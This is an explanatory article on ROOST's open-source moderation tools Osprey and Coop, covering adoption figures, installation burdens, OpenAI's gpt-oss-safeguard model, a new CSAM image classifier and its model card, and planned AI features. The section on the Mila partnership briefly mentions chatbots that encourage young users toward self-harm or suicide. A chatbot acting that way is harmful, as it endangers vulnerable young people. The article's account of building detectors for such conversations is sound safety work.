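Discord gives the largest user count in *How ROOST Is Advancing Online Safety*, with more than 360 million users on platforms that use open-source safety tools. This figure is the platforms' combined audience and doesn't measure how many people the tools have protected. Bluesky accounts for only about 39 million, so most are probably Discord users.

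Download statistics are even harder to interpret. By 13 September 2026, ROOST (2026) had recorded 2,057 separate downloaders copying Coop's code 20,107 times, but only 942 visitors to Coop's GitHub page. Automated systems often copy code without anyone opening the page, which probably explains much of the difference. Developers star projects on GitHub to bookmark them or show approval. In late June, Osprey had 437 stars and Coop had 56. Stars reflect developers' interest, but a platform can run either program without starring it.

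ROOST cannot count every organisation that uses the tools, because they run the software on their own machines and do not have to tell anyone. The number of named adopters is therefore a minimum.

### How hard the tools are to run

Cove's commercial design made Coop difficult for small teams to install, as ROOST admitted in its May roadmap. Garnett, who works at Bluesky, had complained that an early version needed 20 gigabytes of memory. Version 1.0 reduced this to about eight. Garnett estimated that a developer could rent that much memory for around $10 a month.

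Garnett also found no ready-made way to feed a platform's posts into Coop, and Shen agreed that this was missing. Kyodo struggled with incomplete documentation and needed volunteers' help to stop Coop from using too much storage. ROOST's later roadmap includes fixing faults that make Coop's memory use grow over time, offering a version that needs only one database, and making Osprey independent of Google's cloud.

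Even a simpler Coop may be too much for the smallest services. Blaede (2026) reported in *T&S Across the Fediverse* that several platforms in the fediverse, a network of independently run social sites such as Mastodon, planned to connect to Coop. But Blaede doubted that a server for one person or a family should have to run a complete moderation system, and suggested that many servers could share a specialist provider. The company Musubi already sells a hosted version of Coop, according to ROOST's *Coop*. Its customers depend on a vendor, as Smyte's did, but if Musubi withdrew the service, they could still run the software themselves or hire someone else to run it.

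## AI models for safety work, and ROOST's plans

Osprey and Coop rely on AI models to assess what a picture or message contains. ROOST has chosen not to build these models itself because, according to its May 2026 roadmap, they need a different kind of care from ordinary software. Instead, it works with the organisations that make them, helping to release the models and connect them to other tools.

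The choice suited a nonprofit that had no full-time engineers on its development team at the time. A detection model needs labelled examples, computing power and regular retraining, and examples of CSAM are illegal to hold. But the choice leaves ROOST dependent on what companies decide to share. In December 2025 Shen reported "repeated pleas" from users for an openly licensed classifier that could recognise new CSAM. Five months later ROOST still called this an urgent need and invited others to meet it.

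ROOST runs its work on AI models through the ROOST Model Community, which it started in 2025. In May 2026 the community mostly offered help with using models, although ROOST calls it its "detection library" on its website. It had collected papers and datasets, and ran hackathons and office hours where users could pass complaints to a model's developers. On Hugging Face, a public site for sharing AI models, people could compare open safety models on performance and cost. The community also helps small teams turn policies written for human moderators into instructions that a model can follow.

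ROOST also keeps a public directory of open safety tools. In *ROOST in Review*, François (2025) welcomed new contributions from Roblox and IBM but acknowledged that some of the most urgently needed tools, especially for child safety, did not exist in open form.

### gpt-oss-safeguard

The community's first model was gpt-oss-safeguard, which was still the only one ROOST named in its May roadmap. OpenAI released it in late 2025 after what ROOST described as "months of joint technical work". OpenAI worked with ROOST, Discord and the moderation company SafetyKit to adapt the pair of models from its general-purpose gpt-oss models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*. Both are open-weight under the Apache 2.0 licence, so a platform can run them on its own machines without sending its users' messages to OpenAI.

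gpt-oss-safeguard takes a platform's definition of, say, harassment as text. The platform submits its written policy with a message, and the model works through the policy step by step before returning its judgement and reasoning. An ordinary classifier learns one definition from a large set of labelled examples, so a team that wants to change the definition has to label more examples and train the classifier again.

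For example, a gardening forum's policy might let members give plants away and charge the cost of postage, but not sell plants. If a member offers six tomato seedlings free to anyone who pays £3 for postage, the model might reason that the seedlings are free and the £3 covers postage, and return "allowed". If the forum later has trouble with fake postage charges, a moderator can delete the sentence about postage from the policy, and the model will apply the new policy to the next post.

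This partly solves the problem that a shared classifier applies somebody else's rules. OpenAI's training still affects how the model interprets a word such as "insulting" if the policy leaves it undefined. The written reasoning can help a moderator notice a misreading and reword the policy. But a model can give a persuasive explanation for a wrong answer, so a team would still need to test its policy on posts the team has already judged. ROOST's priorities for 2026 include sample policies for particular harms, such as terrorist material.

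The main published result comes from a demanding test in OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*. OpenAI gave each model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the right label for every policy. A model that judged each policy correctly 90% of the time would get all five policies right in a set of five only 59% of the time, if its errors were independent. Both gpt-oss-safeguard models beat the original gpt-oss models and gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI found the result against gpt-5-thinking especially surprising because the safeguard models are so small.

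OpenAI used its own test data, so the result doesn't reliably show how well the models would apply a policy written by a small forum. The models are also slower and more expensive to run than a classifier that returns a single score, because writing out their reasoning takes far more computing per message. A platform with Bluesky's 45 million daily events would probably use Osprey's rules or a small classifier first and save the reasoning model for doubtful cases. The models handle only text, so they cannot help with the images that worry child safety teams most.

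### Classifiers for new abuse images

*Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) describes two main ways to build a classifier for previously unseen CSAM. Developers can train it on material that a body such as NCMEC has confirmed as abusive, or they can combine a nudity detector with a model that estimates age. The second method avoids the legal problem of handling real abuse material, but it can miss an image in which the child's face is hidden or the nudity is not explicit. A platform's engineers usually cannot find out which method a vendor has used.

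François and colleagues counted fewer than five commercial classifiers for new CSAM. Most of the outside classifiers that platforms had disclosed using were Safer, from the child safety nonprofit Thorn, or Google's Content Safety API. According to OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, the Google tool gives each image or video a priority for human review, with higher priorities for files more likely to be abusive. Coop already supported the Google tool when OpenAI released a competitor.

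OpenAI announced its image classifier on 16 November 2026, and a Coop connection was ready the same day. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), NCMEC helped OpenAI design, train and evaluate the classifier. OpenAI says it is the first broadly available classifier with a separate signal for whether suspected CSAM may be AI-generated.

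Organisations can use the classifier for free if OpenAI approves their application. They must have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), Coop is the only free tool that does both. ROOST concludes that organisations of any size can now detect, review and report CSAM "without paying for any part of the process". The software is free, but a platform still has to pay for servers and its moderators' time.

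The new classifier does not meet the request Shen described. OpenAI runs the model on its own systems and offers access through an API, so users cannot inspect it, adapt it or keep running it if OpenAI withdraws it. Smyte's customers were in a similar position in 2018, though a platform that lost OpenAI's classifier would still have Coop and could connect it to another classifier. There is still good reason to be cautious about open release, because offenders could practise on a downloaded copy.

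ROOST expects wider access to change the official statistics. A few companies file the overwhelming majority of reports to child safety hotlines, while thousands of registered providers report too little or nothing. If more of them start looking for abuse, the number of reports may rise even if the amount of abuse does not.

### Why accuracy falls on real traffic

In the model card that OpenAI (2026) published with the classifier, the company explains why results from a test set can look very different on a working platform. The main reason is that abusive images are rare among ordinary uploads. Suppose a classifier finds 95% of abusive images and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. These invented figures show what happens when the same classifier moves from a test set, half of it abusive, to a million uploads containing 100 abusive images:

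| | Test set | Real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Images checked | 20,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Abusive images | 10,000 | 100 |
| Abusive images flagged | 9,500 | 95 |
| Harmless images flagged | 10 | About 1,000 |
| Share of flags that are right | 99.9% | About 9% |

The classifier is equally good in both columns, but on real traffic about 1,000 of its 1,095 flags are false alarms, because even a tiny error rate produces many mistakes among 999,900 harmless images. Any false alarm might be a family's holiday photograph, so a platform needs people to check the flags before it reports anyone, and it needs to know roughly how many to expect. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would leave about 100 false alarms, and nearly half the flags would be correct.

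OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer user uploads than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive images. According to Newsroom America, the company also said flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse, which follows from finding the same number of abusive images among roughly half as many flags. Moderators would therefore have to look at far fewer harmless pictures.

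Three early users also reported results, but they measured different things. At fal, which hosts image and video generators, reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new CSAM. The video-making service invideo AI said that one in four flagged cases led to a ban. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. A photo-sharing forum should not expect a rate as high as fal's, which is much higher than the 9% in the invented example. The difference may be because fal's figure covers only high-confidence flags, or because people attempt to make abusive images more often on a generator than on an ordinary social network.

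### The children the classifier misses

The most worrying result in the model card is a racial gap in detection. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's main detection signal caught 61.3% of the abusive images labeled "Black", compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups it reported. If the test images resemble real ones, abuse of Black children is at least twice as likely to go unnoticed, because the signal missed about 39% of the images labeled "Black" and between 10% and 16% of those in the other groups.

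Rodriguez and colleagues do not identify a cause. They note that OpenAI depends on datasets from other organisations and that US racial categories are a poor measure of how people look. A classifier trained on Britain's national database of abuse images would probably have different weaknesses. OpenAI's competitors don't publish comparable figures, so nobody can say whether they do better.

According to ROOST, the classifier also performs worse on images of the youngest children, and OpenAI has not tested it on video. Platforms can compensate by sending more images of very young children to moderators, even when the classifier gives them low scores, and by keeping another tool for video. The racial gap is harder to compensate for in the same way, since platforms would have to sort images by race before deciding which ones to check.

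### The argument for model cards

In 2019, Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and others proposed that developers publish a short "model card" with each AI model, describing its purpose, performance and limits. The cards became common for other kinds of AI, but not in child safety. In April 2026, Mitchell argued for using them in child safety too, together with François and Rao of ROOST, Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face and J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University.

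Their argument is mainly practical. Without performance figures, a team can set its thresholds badly or hire the wrong number of reviewers. In the five writers' experience, organisations routinely give up on child safety tools because they cannot evaluate them or work out how to integrate them. They say the lack of technical detail has also hurt policymaking and halted several child safety programmes in the European Union.

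They attribute the delay partly to weak competition. Developers of general-purpose models had hundreds of rivals, so publishing reliable figures helped them win customers. A platform looking for a CSAM classifier has very few choices, and switching would be expensive.

Testing is also unusually hard. The law limits holding the images, labelling them reliably takes experts, and test sets go out of date as offenders change their methods. François and colleagues describe a "tragedy of first movers", in which no company wants to publish imperfect results while its competitors publish nothing. Rodriguez and colleagues add that companies fear criticism and legal liability if they admit how many cases they miss.

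Another objection is that a model card could help offenders. François and colleagues reply that offenders find weaknesses anyway and that platforms should have several layers of defence. This reply is more convincing for a model card than for a downloadable classifier, because offenders can't test images against a table of error rates. But they could learn from the table which kinds of image are most likely to get through. Hash matching can't catch new images, so a platform's second layer would have to be users' reports and rules about suspicious behaviour, such as those in Osprey.

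To get around the legal obstacle, the five suggest closed evaluation servers. A trusted body such as NCMEC or Britain's Internet Watch Foundation would keep a secure set of verified images. It would run the models developers submit and return only the results, broken down by type of content and by group. Every vendor would face the same test, so the first company to publish would have a basis for comparison. The test would still reflect the cases these bodies have on file, so it could miss kinds of abuse that people rarely report.

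In Coop, ROOST gives every outside detection tool a space for a model card. The space stays visibly empty if the vendor supplies no information, which gives vendors a small incentive to supply it. According to ROOST, OpenAI's card is the first for any CSAM classifier. François and Shen, with three other writers, praised the card in a November article. Their praise is not impartial, because OpenAI is one of ROOST's founding partners, but the article also highlights the racial gap and calls on OpenAI to investigate it.

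In the card, OpenAI asks for shared, independent tests of CSAM detection systems. ROOST has started research into the accuracy of these tools under Rebecca Portnoff, its first scientific fellow, and says it looks forward to working with OpenAI on it. Portnoff knows the subject well, but she also works for Thorn, which makes Safer. The study will be more convincing if ROOST publishes its methods and lets someone without a product in the field check how it treats Safer. ROOST's November announcement contained no results.

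### Chatbots and young people

ROOST may next get models from Mila, the AI research institute in Montreal that Yoshua Bengio founded. The two signed a partnership in late May 2026 during a meeting of G7 digital ministers in Paris. They plan to work together on research, datasets, evaluation and tools, focusing first on young people who use chatbots for friendship and emotional support. In the announcement, Mila (2026) pointed out that general content filters are not designed to detect the psychological signs of trouble in such conversations.

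The first tools are meant to detect when a chatbot encourages a young person toward self-harm or suicide, and to direct that person to help. Mila had already begun work on such safeguards at its AI Safety Studio, which opened in October 2025, and had held a hackathon on youth safety in March 2026. The partners hope to address violent extremism and child sexual exploitation later. They gave no release dates.

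A useful detector will have to distinguish a teenager who is asking for support from one in immediate danger, a difficulty François and colleagues had described two months earlier. A model that is too sensitive puts vulnerable young people under surveillance when they look for help, and one that is not sensitive enough misses real crises. A detector also has to distinguish discussion of self-harm from encouragement of it. Openness would let outsiders examine how Mila and ROOST make these distinctions.

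### Plans for AI in Osprey and Coop

In its May roadmap, ROOST proposes two pieces of groundwork before adding more AI to its programs. One is a shared data layer. Osprey and Coop now receive only the information a platform sends with each event, while an account's history or reputation score may be stored in another system. Platforms also organise their data differently, with buyers, sellers and listings in a marketplace, for example, and players and teams in a game.

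The proposed layer has three parts. In what ROOST calls an Entity Graph Declaration, the marketplace would describe what kinds of things it has and how they are connected. A Content Enrichment interface would let the tools fetch more information about any of them, and a Graph Query Protocol would let an investigator follow the connections. A moderator reviewing a suspicious listing in Coop could then see, without opening another program, that its seller shares a bank account with three banned sellers.

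The other piece is a taxonomy of safety decisions, a common set of categories for people and automated tools. Platforms usually have clear rules for a single bad post but seldom define patterns that involve many accounts. For example, forty new accounts might each post a restaurant review within ten minutes. No single review breaks a rule, but together they look like a paid campaign. Under the proposal, Coop could treat the case as a known violation, a borderline case for review, or a new kind of behaviour that needs a category. Decisions about new behaviour would extend the taxonomy.

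With this in place, ROOST hopes to add AI assistance from 2027. In Coop, a model would summarise a case and reason through the platform's policy, and a person would still be involved in the decision. ROOST also wants to develop test datasets with specialist organisations, so platforms can compare a model's answers with decisions that experts have validated. In Osprey, analysts could ask questions in ordinary language, and the software would look for unusual behaviour or clusters of similar accounts that no rule covers yet. Some Osprey users already connect it to a language model to search events and write rules.

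These plans are tentative and depend partly on users' feedback. ROOST was still working on code-free rule editing in the second half of 2026, so the AI features could easily be delayed. In May, ROOST was exploring a nearer-term feature that would let a team choose an open-weight model and run it inside Coop. This would make models such as gpt-oss-safeguard much easier for platforms without machine learning engineers to use.

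ROOST has promised that versions of its tools without AI will remain available to organisations that prefer them, but how long it supports those versions will depend on each project's own policy. An old version that no longer receives security fixes would be a poor choice for handling abuse reports.

For platforms outside the United States, ROOST also wants Coop to support a reporting format from INHOPE, an international association of child abuse hotlines, alongside Coop's connection to NCMEC. ROOST acknowledges that many safety tools assume English-speaking staff with fast internet connections, although much of the world's moderation work happens elsewhere.

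For now, ROOST will not build age verification or identity systems, because many specialised teams already do. It also will not make tools for users of online platforms, such as personal filters or forms for reporting abuse, but it would like someone else to build a reporting form that sends users' complaints straight into Coop.
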